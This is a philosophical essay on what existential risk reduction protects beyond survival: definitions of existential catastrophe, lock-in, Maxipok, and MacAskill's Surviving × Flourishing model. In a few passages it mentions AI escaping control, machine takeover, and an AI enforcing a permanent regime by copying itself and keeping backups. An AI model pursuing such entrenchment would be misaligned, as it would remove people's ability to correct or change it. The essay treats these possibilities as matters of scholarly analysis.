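# What existential risk reduction should protect besides survival, and how to state it

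## What existential risk is, and what bare survival leaves out

Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, large asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Since the early 2000s a small academic field has studied how likely such disasters are and how to prevent them. This work also raises the ethical question of what prevention would save and why that matters so much. Human lives are only part of the answer, because under the field's own definitions some disasters are existential even though the species survives, and the disappearance of the species is sometimes not a disaster.

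### The standard definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had reworded this to a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of that life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks Bostrom's definition is probably the most cited. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened it to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He saw no need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

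Strictly, Ord's phrase defines an existential *catastrophe*, and an existential *risk* is the chance of one. Writers confuse the two fairly often. For example, an essay written for the research group Convergence Analysis cites a model whose authors gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic surely carries some existential risk already.

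The words "desirable" and "potential" in these definitions both involve value judgements. Bostrom was open about this for "desirable". His 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on but never develops into something posthuman, with capacities far beyond ours), shrieks (a posthuman world arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value). He conceded that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. For example, he wrote, if a desirable posthuman world is one that as many as possible of the people now alive get to see, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then unless medicine or cryonics had saved them. He left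 open whether that view of what is desirable is right.

Even classing extinction as an existential disaster requires a value judgement. Bostrom noted that it assumes being alive is not worse than never existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it is worse, humanity would not suffer an existential disaster by agreeing to stop having children and dying out.

"Potential" has to mean potential for something good, even though the word sounds more factual than that. Humanity has the potential to become cruel on an enormous scale, but nobody would call the loss of that potential a catastrophe. Greaves similarly concludes that the more plausible definitions of "potential", though they differ a good deal, are all at least partly evaluative. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, dropped the word and defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss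 of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. This definition is tidier, but it still depends on what counts as valuable, and they said only that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She points out that this definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad. Some people doubt that it is, because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or because of the harm humans do to other animals.

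*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral assumptions. That criticism seems fair of "potential" as people commonly use it, but less fair of Bostrom's original paper, which states several of its assumptions openly. A historical survey by Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, supports the suspicion that definitions of existential risk are linked to researchers' values. They trace a first wave of research to transhumanism, which hopes to see humanity remake itself through technology, and a second to longtermism, which aims to create as much value as possible. Researchers in a third wave study global systems and take comparatively little interest in ethics. The transhumanist influence is visible in the 2002 scheme's category of "crunch", which would count it as an existential disaster if humanity lived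 well for a million years but stayed human.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects instead that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk needlessly high, so that historical violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom did write that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "endurable" for humanity as a whole, though he immediately added that this did not make it acceptable. His threshold depends on whether a harm is permanent and global, which is separate from how morally grave it is. Still, he also described the world wars and the great plagues as "mere ripples" in the larger picture, so the objection is understandable.

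### Where survival and catastrophe come apart

Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. They want to call the takeover, rather than the eruption, the existential catastrophe, because the worst of the damage came then. On that view, the takeover would have been an existential catastrophe even if the volcano had never erupted and humanity had lived on under the regime indefinitely.

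The takeover in this story is a *lock-in*, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power are very hard to change. A non-extinction catastrophe can also happen without a tyrant. Ord gave the Los Angeles Review of Books the example of a disaster that destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that people remain foragers for ever.

Most people would hate to live in these cases, which makes them easier to judge. A harder case removes the misery. Suppose some far more powerful beings kept a few thousand humans roughly as we keep giant pandas. The keepers feed them well, treat their illnesses, arrange for them to breed, and guard the enclosures against every hazard. The species might last longer this way than it would have on its own. Most people will still feel that something has gone badly wrong, but they may not agree about what. Some will point to the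 billions of good lives that nobody will now lead, others to the captives' lack of say in their own future, and others to everything humans might have made or discovered. These are separate objections, because if the enclosures held a hundred billion contented people, the first would mostly disappear and the other two would remain.

The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, and Greaves gives two reasons. First, humanity has to end eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, and if it ends as late as physics allows, nothing is lost that anyone could have saved. That is why Bostrom's later definition includes the word "premature". Second, the species could end by turning into another one, through ordinary evolution or its own technology, or by giving way to beings of a different kind that have whatever made humans matter.

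An essay in Salon (2023) usefully distinguishes three kinds of extinction. *Terminal* extinction is the end of our species, whatever comes afterwards. *Final* extinction is the end of our species with no successors. In *normative* extinction, there are successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have. The essay is hostile to the techno-utopian movements it describes and accuses them of not caring about terminal extinction as such.

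The sources differ on what properties successors ought to have, which is again a question of value. For Greaves, the properties that matter are intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experience). She allows that even a takeover by machines that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create many beings with good lives. Ord speaks of "humanity" for a different reason. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quote, he explains that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that the word should cover any new moral agents we give rise to. Intelligent beings who had good lives but did not respond to moral reasons would therefore meet Greaves's condition but not Ord's.

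From here on, "extinction" means the end of humanity with no morally valuable successor. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Humanity ending at the heat death of the universe does not count as an existential catastrophe, because it destroys none of that worth. An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe. These definitions leave "valuable" and "worth" undefined, and any account of why the future matters is an attempt to define them.

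How people fill them affects what they should do now. A permanent world government with total surveillance might well make it less likely that anyone releases an engineered plague, but it would also be close to the regime in the story above. Someone who wants only that humans survive has a reason to build it and little reason not to. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, at least avoids that mistake, because it counts a permanent tyranny as a loss too.

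### What a proposed value has to do

Philosophers distinguish the *final* value of a thing, which it has for its own sake, from its *instrumental* value, which it has for what it brings about. A vaccine has instrumental value, happiness has final value on most views, and friendship plausibly has both. The distinction is easy to lose in discussions of existential risk because nearly anything good about a society may also help it survive. For instance, people who trust one another will probably cope better with a pandemic. That is a reason to want trust, but only as a means, and it no longer applies if a distrustful population with better filters and faster vaccines would survive just as well. That trust is part of what survival is *for* is a separate claim, which a record of successful pandemic responses could not establish.

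The *ground* of existential risk reduction is what makes it worth doing, and this too can differ from what moves people to do it. An engineer might work on detecting new pathogens because her brother died of influenza, while the work is worth doing mainly because of people who will live thousands of years from now. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means we can't infer the ground from the motive. The sum of future happiness could be important even if it moves nobody, and pictures of distant colonies could attract volunteers even if settling the galaxy isn't worthwhile.

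In the book chapter *Existential risk*, Ord (2020) lists several sources of concern together: the destruction of humanity's potential, the betrayal of our past, the well-being of future generations, and the virtues and vices of civilisations. Any of these could be a ground for concern or only a motive for it. For example, the dead may have handed us a project that we owe it to them to continue, or thinking about them may just be an effective way to get people to notice the unborn.

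A value proposed as the thing to protect therefore has to do three things. It has to justify spending money and effort on preventing existential catastrophe when they could relieve suffering today. It has to be able to motivate people, since the work needs staff, voters and funds over a long time. And it has to help people tell better choices from worse ones, including when humanity would survive either way.

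A value can justify existential risk reduction, motivate people to work on it, or help them choose between possible futures, and it is easy to find candidates that do only one of these. Bare survival motivates almost everybody, but it gives no way to choose between two futures that both contain survivors. Nobody could object to protecting "whatever we care about", but the phrase ranks nothing until somebody specifies what we care about. The demands are also not equally strict, because failing to justify the work is a worse flaw than failing to motivate people. A value that justifies the work without motivating people may still be the true reason for it, but its advocates will need another way to get people to act. That raises an awkward question about honesty if the public appeal is very different from the real reason.

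### Four test futures

Abstract claims about value are easier to compare when each is applied to the same concrete cases. The four futures below last equally long, and none contains war, famine or torture. All except the modest community have very large populations of the same size. "Happy" describes how the inhabitants feel and how they judge their own lives. Theories of welfare disagree about whether being happy is enough to make a life good.

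In *isolated comfort*, people are happy and free. They choose their own occupations and amusements, and they can change how their society works if they want to. Almost none of them has a close relationship with a friend, partner or relative. People gradually stopped forming such relationships, though nobody forbade them.

In *modest community*, humanity stays small and remains on Earth, though no authority limits its numbers or keeps it from leaving. People know one another well, look after one another, and are moderately happy, with ordinary disappointments and griefs.

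In *guided contentment*, people are happy, with warm families and lasting friendships. A few people permanently fixed the way of life that everyone follows, and later generations cannot change it, whatever they think of it.

In *successors*, non-human beings replace us, and they are as happy as we would have been. The change is nonviolent, with fewer humans born in each generation until there are none. We may have created the successors, or they may have evolved. The description doesn't specify whether they love one another, respond to moral reasons, or remember us.

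## Whether it is enough to aim at survival

Humans survive in three of the four test futures, and most people would care a good deal which of those three came about. There is still a serious case for aiming only at survival, which starts from the fact that people disagree about what else to protect.

### Survival as a common cause

Someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living could spend her days in galleries, or fund painters by taking a well-paid job. But she also has a reason to help prevent extinction, because nobody will paint or look at paintings once humanity is gone. The same reasoning applies to friendship, knowledge, justice and religious devotion, and even to minor values such as punctuality. It also applies to values that conflict, such as tradition and novelty, because people who prize either one need humanity to survive for the future they want.

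The *common cause* argument is that preventing extinction has at least instrumental value whichever goods have final value, because extinction would end any such good and rule out all future instances of it. Nobody has to settle which goods those are. This is also a practical advantage, because governments that will never agree on what a good society looks like may still agree not to build a weapon that could kill everyone.

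The argument shows only that preventing extinction is good, which few people doubted. It makes prevention a priority only if extinction is also reasonably likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. If both are true, the case is strong, because a lifetime spent promoting art directly would add little compared with all the art that might be lost to extinction.

Even then, the argument doesn't apply to everyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which means bringing about more of it, from honouring it, which means acting on it oneself. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, but need not care how honest people are in the year 5000. The argument also doesn't apply to people who think duties to family and neighbours outweigh any duty to distant strangers, and it counts against survival for anyone who thinks life contains more bad than good. Appealing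 to uncertainty about which goods matter doesn't solve this, because a person can also be unsure whether goods are things to promote at all.

A bigger gap is that people could survive without doing what members of the coalition value. The art lover needs survivors who make art. Someone who cares only about friendship gets almost nothing from a future where people are comfortable but isolated, and someone who cares only about self-government gets very little from one where people are content but guided by others. By their own standards, these futures are not much better than extinction. The coalition's members therefore agree when the choice is between extinction and survival of some kind, but disagree once they have to choose between ways of surviving.

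### The assumption behind Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule deals with part of this problem, since it counts a permanent tyranny as a failure too. He had already written in 2003 that utilitarians who simply add up everyone's welfare should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". But Maxipok treats all futures without an existential catastrophe alike, even if some are much better than others.

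Aiming only at survival would do little harm if all the futures in which humanity survives were nearly equal in value. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls the assumption of two categories *Dichotomy* and defines it precisely. The assumption is that the difference humanity and its descendants make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high figure, and that nothing we do can produce a result in between. If that is true, and if we can make the high outcome more likely, then hardly anything else matters by comparison, because improving a future that stays close to either figure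 adds little.

To see what Maxipok leaves out, it helps to split the effect of an action in two, as Forethought does. Put the value of an existential catastrophe at zero. For any action x, let P_x be the probability that no catastrophe happens, and let K_x be the expected value of the future if none does. The expected value of the future given x is then P_x K_x. Let b be a baseline action, which in the paper means wasting the time or money one controls. The impact of x is the difference between the two:

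P_x K_x − P_b K_b

Subtracting P_x K_b and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the terms:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The left term is the *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The right term is the *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Forethought takes Maxipok to imply that, in the most important decisions, any action that does nearly as well as possible overall also does nearly as well as possible on existential impact alone. For instance, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

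The paper's main counterexample is a choice about world government. Terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If we ignore other risks and set the value of a future in which humanity survives without such a government at 1, then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the government makes things worse. Maxipok would reject a regime of total surveillance that ruined the future, but it favours this government because a loss of 5 per cent is far too small to count as an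 existential catastrophe.

If a measure removes an extinction risk of r and permanently reduces the future's value by a fraction L, its impact is r − L. If the risk were 10 per cent instead of 1, the same government would be worth having, with an impact of 0.05. The example shows that lowering existential risk and improving the future can conflict, but not how often they do. The 5 per cent figure is assumed, and nobody knows how to measure how much a real institution would reduce the future's value over millions of years.

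### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Dichotomy sounds implausible at first, because a permanent dictator could presumably create a society of almost any quality, from the worst possible to the best. But Forethought takes the arguments for it seriously.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. If so, a future that started at 1 per cent of the best possible value might end up at 90 per cent. But the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or arrange never to learn it. To support Dichotomy, it would have to be close to certain that moral views converge, and it surely isn't.

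Another argument rests on the premise that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the others that people are likely to choose. Forethought uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If typical uses produce less than a thousandth as much, then even a pleasant-looking civilisation is close to worthless compared with one that fills its territory with valorium.

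The evidence on whether the best experiences are far better than merely good ones is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly. Most people also seem unwilling to trade ten years as good as their best moments for a one in a thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right, since none of this tells us much about beings whose minds differ greatly from ours.

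Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the future. Some might produce valorium while others build temples or collect planets. The future's total value could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much each group controlled, and people today might be able to influence those shares. This is probably the best argument against Dichotomy, though it is weaker if there are very many groups. With millions of independent territories, good and bad choices might average out, so most surviving futures would have similar totals that nobody could easily change.

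Forethought also argues from uncertainty. If we are unsure whether futures fall into two clusters (Dichotomy) or spread out evenly, our overall expectation is a mixture of the two, which includes many futures in the middle. Forethought notes that the best outcomes might be far better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, in which case the possibility of Dichotomy would dominate the mixture. But anyone who reasons this way must also give weight to theories on which the best outcomes are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary ones. The expected value soon exceeds any finite number, which suggests that the method is flawed.

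A defender of Maxipok could drop Dichotomy and claim that only catastrophes have lasting effects. On this view, laws, wars and empires would all fade eventually, but extinction would not. However, this supports a narrower rule than Maxipok. If everything short of the end of civilisation fades, tyrannies do too, and there would be no special reason to prevent a takeover by machines either, since the machines would carry on a civilisation that humans had started.

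Forethought thinks that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself, store backups and check its current goals against the originals. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of space could last forever. Even a short-lived regime might matter, if it used ten years in power to secure another twenty and acquired such an AI system in that time. Neither mechanism exists yet, so the estimate is a judgement. But even a modest chance that something other than a catastrophe has lasting effects is enough reason not to look only at catastrophes.

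### Surviving times Flourishing

How much could there be to gain from improving futures that contain no catastrophe? The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, approaches this with a model that has two variables. *Surviving*, or S, is the probability that nothing this century locks the world into a future worth almost nothing. *Flourishing*, or F, is how good we should expect the future to be if nothing does. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a "best feasible" future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. The expected value of the future is then approximately

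EV = S × F

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026), a longer supplement, derives this in a few steps. The expected value of the future is the probability of surviving the century times the value of the future if we do, plus the probability of not surviving times the value of the future if we don't. The second term is roughly zero by definition. The supplement also treats the chance of surviving later centuries as fixed, so it multiplies every option equally and drops out of the comparison.

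MacAskill roughly guesses that S is above 80 per cent and F is below 10 per cent. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future has an expected value of 0.08. Removing all existential risk would raise that to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising Flourishing to 1 would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all existential risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

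The ratio changes enormously with the estimates.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all existential risk | Gain from raising Flourishing to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

These ratios compare the sizes of two gaps, not how much a year's work or a million pounds would do to close each one. Still, anyone who is optimistic about survival but pessimistic about what follows should find them unsettling.

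MacAskill adds that the worlds we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, Flourishing is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. In a badly run one, the figures are 1 per cent and 38 per cent. If we learn that our efforts just prevented a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that we live in the badly run world. Expected Flourishing is then 1.9 per cent, down from 10 per cent. He grants that higher risk could sometimes go with higher Flourishing, though he thinks that less likely.

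He also argues that human extinction might be less final than people assume. If a pandemic killed every human but left other species alive, he thinks it more likely than not that some other animal would eventually develop a civilisation. That would lower the stakes only if the new civilisation were worth having, and the successors future raises the same question.

The results depend on where one draws the line between the two variables. MacAskill draws it very low, counting a future as a failure of Surviving only if its value is within a tenth of one per cent of zero. If we instead count any event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value, then a lock-in that leaves us with a tenth of that value is an existential catastrophe, and preventing it is ordinary existential risk reduction. Bostrom's category of "shrieks", posthuman worlds that realise only a narrow band of what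 was desirable, already included cases like this. So part of the dispute is about how to classify such cases. Two kinds of case fall outside both definitions: a small permanent loss, as with the world government, and a future that turns out poorly although no event ever closed off anything better. Modest community might be an example of the second, because its people are always free to leave Earth and never do.

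### Why a great future may be hard to reach

The most striking ratios require Flourishing to be low. Many people would not expect this if humanity avoids disaster and grows immensely rich. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) try to explain why humanity might still end up with only a tenth of what it could have had. They call a future "eutopia" if it is worth at least 90 per cent as much as the best feasible one, and "mostly-great" if it is worth more than half as much.

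They define these percentages by gambles. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. This makes their conclusion harder to accept than it first sounds. In what they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, science advances safely, war is over, and hardly any animal suffers. A gamble might replace this world with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay with readers' comments, concedes that our intuitive judgement is strongly against this gamble, but argues that the judgement is wrong.

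One reason to doubt that survival is enough is that a future society could make enormous moral mistakes without any of its members complaining. For thousands of years most people lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often they did not see anything wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that we are in a similar position now. They point to the tens of billions of farmed animals living in misery each year, and add that people with religious, conservative, environmentalist and socialist views each see some enormous failing in the present world. A future society might create vast numbers of digital beings and treat them as property, or give them votes and lose what was distinctive about human values. It might fill the galaxy with blissful minds that know nothing and love nobody, which would be magnificent if pleasure is all that matters and a terrible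 waste if it isn't. Many such choices have no safe option. For example, settling other stars would be a catastrophe according to some environmentalist views, while leaving them alone would be a catastrophe according to other views.

The list gives good reason to think that a society can easily go wrong, but weaker evidence of how much value each mistake would destroy. A world with one dreadful flaw might still have 60 per cent of the value of an ideal one. Many moral views imply that a flawed society would fall far short of the ideal, but the correct view may not be one of them.

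Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A very low score on one factor then makes the total value low, even if the other scores are high. They give the example of six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

*No Easy Eutopia* then assumes that each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With N factors, the expected value of the future is one half to the power of N. The paper uses five factors, which gives an expected value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Slightly more than half of all futures in the model are worth less than 0.01, and only about one in 1,300 is worth more than 0.5.

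The essay calls the 99.9th percentile the best feasible future in this example, but elsewhere it defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile. On that definition, the best feasible future scores about 0.64 in the model instead of 0.48, and the average future is worth about 5 per cent of it instead of 6.5 per cent. This correction hardly changes the conclusion. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* also concludes that very few worlds would be mostly great if value worked this way.

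In this model, many futures are near the bottom in value but there is no cluster near the top, so the model does not support Dichotomy. Most survivors would have a poor future compared with what was possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail, including our ways of revising them. He imagined a mind that shared almost all human values but never got bored. It might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Even if everything in that experience were good, the future as a whole would be nearly worthless to us.

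In terms of the product model, Yudkowsky described one factor dropping to zero while a powerful optimiser drives up all the others. His argument is most convincing for that kind of mind. If an ordinary human society undervalued novelty, some people would still get bored, and they would probably try to change it. Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry to societies that humans run. They even count keeping the characteristic values of the early twenty-first century as a way to fail, because people would forgo whatever they might learn by further reflection. They disagree with Yudkowsky less than it seems, because he wanted to preserve our ways of changing our minds as well as our present opinions.

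### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model illustrates fragility, but somebody who doesn't already think of value that way has no reason to accept it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more systematic argument that doesn't depend on multiplying factors. For each view of how to value futures, they ask how likely humanity is to reach a mostly-great future if it survives and people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best. They call a view *fussy* if the chance is very low, say under 1 per cent, and more *easygoing* the higher the chance is.

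*Linear* views, on which value grows in proportion to resources, are fussy for two reasons. First, humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Modest community, with its small population on a single planet, would be worth practically nothing. Second, if the best use of resources is much better than the alternatives, even a civilisation that reached every galaxy would have to put nearly everything to nearly the best use to achieve most of what was possible. *No Easy Eutopia* treats that condition as likely and *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about it, but the first reason doesn't depend on it.

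Linear views also imply that we should prefer wild gambles. A 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia in our own solar system. Many people take this as a reason to think that value is *bounded*, meaning that no amount of good things could raise it above some ceiling. For example, the value of a future might be a function of everyone's total welfare that rises steeply at first and then flattens out. If the ceiling is fairly low, common-sense utopia could be close to it, and a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as possible.

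That would be an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is surprisingly hard to construct one. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, then humanity probably adds only a tiny amount to an enormous total. A small stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so in practice the view behaves like a linear one. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply only to the difference humanity makes. But such a view can, oddly, rank one option above another even though the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

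How a bounded view ranks futures also depends on how it combines good things with bad ones. One could apply the flattening function to the goods and the bads separately and then add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the function once. Suppose the function turns any amount x into x/(1 + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1. Compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. Applying the function separately gives the first future 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so the second ranks higher. Applying it once to the net amounts, 9 and 5, gives the first future 0.9 and the second 0.83, so the first ranks higher.

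Separate counting is extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose the good in one star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and bads count as heavily as goods. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a civilisation spread over all of them devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, it would contain a star system's worth of bad. That would take it halfway to the floor, so its total value could not exceed half of the maximum. A mostly-great future would therefore have to be almost entirely free of suffering and other evils, which is another very narrow target.

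Joint counting is easygoing, but it also has strange results. A million galaxies of misery would exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, and adding one utopian solar system would then raise the total from the level of extinction to near the best possible. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposed multiplying average welfare by a flattening function of the number of people. This avoids the jump, because one more happy solar system barely changes the average or the number of people. The reply was that this view still has to apply only to the difference humanity makes.

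Most of these views face a further problem. It is natural to think that there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, since it seems a hell can always be made worse by making it bigger. But then a tiny chance of an immense hell can outweigh a near-certainty of utopia, making the expected value of human survival negative. This is a disturbing result for anyone who hoped to defend aiming at survival by putting a low limit on how good the future can be.

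The implications are less clear than the essay suggests. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that can assign every future a number. They set aside views on which some futures are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Easygoing views may well make up a small share of the possible formulas, but we don't choose between moral theories by counting formulas. Common-sense judgement about the gambles still favours the easygoing answer, and each of the fussy views conflicts with that judgement in some case.

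For someone undecided between such views, the choice of policy can depend on how she weighs them against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious one that has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible dystopia. One method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every theory. The cautious policy is then overwhelmingly better, because on one of the theories they include, the dystopia is ten thousand times as bad as the best future is good. Another method makes the two policies almost equal, and a third clearly favours the ambitious one. There is no consensus on which method is right.

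### How much of the argument survives

The factors in the product model could be correlated, because a society that is wise, rich and good at settling disputes will probably get many things right together. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.03. The chance of a mostly-great future would rise from one in 1,300 to about 13 per cent, even though the average score for each factor had not changed.

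High scores could also partly make up for low ones. Suppose that value is the fifth root of the product. A zero on any factor still makes a future worthless, but moderate shortfalls reduce its value much less. The expected value is then 0.40, and more than a quarter of futures are worth over 0.5. This is awkward for the original model because the product and its fifth root rank all possible futures in the same order and differ only about gambles. Someone could therefore accept every comparison that the product makes between two futures without accepting that most futures are nearly worthless. That extra claim needs support from judgements about risking extinction, and those judgements seemed to favour common-sense utopia.

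Fragility can also count against working on Flourishing. Another commenter on the summary observed that if value depends on many independent factors, improving one still leaves the others wrong. Raising the value of the future from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible is a tenfold improvement but a tiny absolute gain. Much more can be gained in worlds where things tend to go right by default, and the most useful thing in those worlds may be to prevent a disruption, such as a bizarre permanent dictatorship. One reply was that a hundred factors would make the case hopeless, but five might not. Even with five, though, perfecting one only raises the expected value from about 3 to about 6 per cent. It would be better to look for changes that improve many factors at once.

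People can aim at a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. *No Easy Eutopia* deliberately leaves efforts to hit the target out of its estimate, so it can't establish on its own that Flourishing is as low as 10 per cent.

MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. He notes that people already want to survive. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. There is no comparable demand for, say, a fair division of other solar systems. This makes work on Flourishing more neglected, but it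 could also make it harder, because advocates would first have to persuade people to care. A single company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, whereas rules about space or the rights of digital beings would need wide agreement, and some people would actively oppose them. Much of the work may also come too early or too late to make a difference.

On the other hand, he recalls that ten years ago, reducing the risk from AI and engineered pathogens looked just as hopeless, and that he was sceptical himself. Research and new organisations changed that. The precedent is encouraging, but it is a small sample, and fear of death also helped those fields.

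He estimates overall that the problem of poor Flourishing is around 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving. He thinks it is also 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, this would make work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. He claims only that its value is at least comparable, which suggests that he doesn't put much weight on the numbers. That caution seems sensible, because nobody has yet shown that a particular project raised Flourishing, while a vaccine stockpile or a better filter has fairly predictable effects.

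Defenders of Maxipok can also reply that Bostrom described it as a rule of thumb at best, and a single case where a rule of thumb goes wrong does not refute it. The fair test is whether people who follow Maxipok do better than people who follow some other rule they could actually apply. *Beyond Existential Risk* attacks a stronger version, which covers every one of the most important decisions. Someone can accept the world-government case and still think that existential risk deserves most of our attention. They might also hold a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most of the lock-ins that would make the future worse would make it drastically worse. Those drastically worse lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

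Forethought proposes replacing Maxipok with a rule to avoid bad lock-ins, improve the ones that happen, and give priority to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. In principle this covers everything Maxipok covers and more, but it is harder to use. People with very different values can often tell whether a policy makes extinction less likely, but they will disagree about which lock-ins are improvements, so the new rule loses some of the agreement that made survival an attractive aim.

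When a policy affects only the chance of extinction, that agreement is worth keeping, and survival is a good enough aim. It is not enough when two policies offer similar chances of survival but lead to different societies, or when one of them improves safety but causes a permanent loss. Choosing between isolated comfort and guided contentment, for example, requires deciding how good a happy life is without friends or without the freedom to change how one lives.

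## The welfare of future people

One surviving society may be better than another because its people have better lives, and good lives may also be why survival matters. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it prevents an enormous number of people from ever living, most of whom would have had good lives. Some philosophers go further and think that welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, is the only thing that makes the future worth saving.

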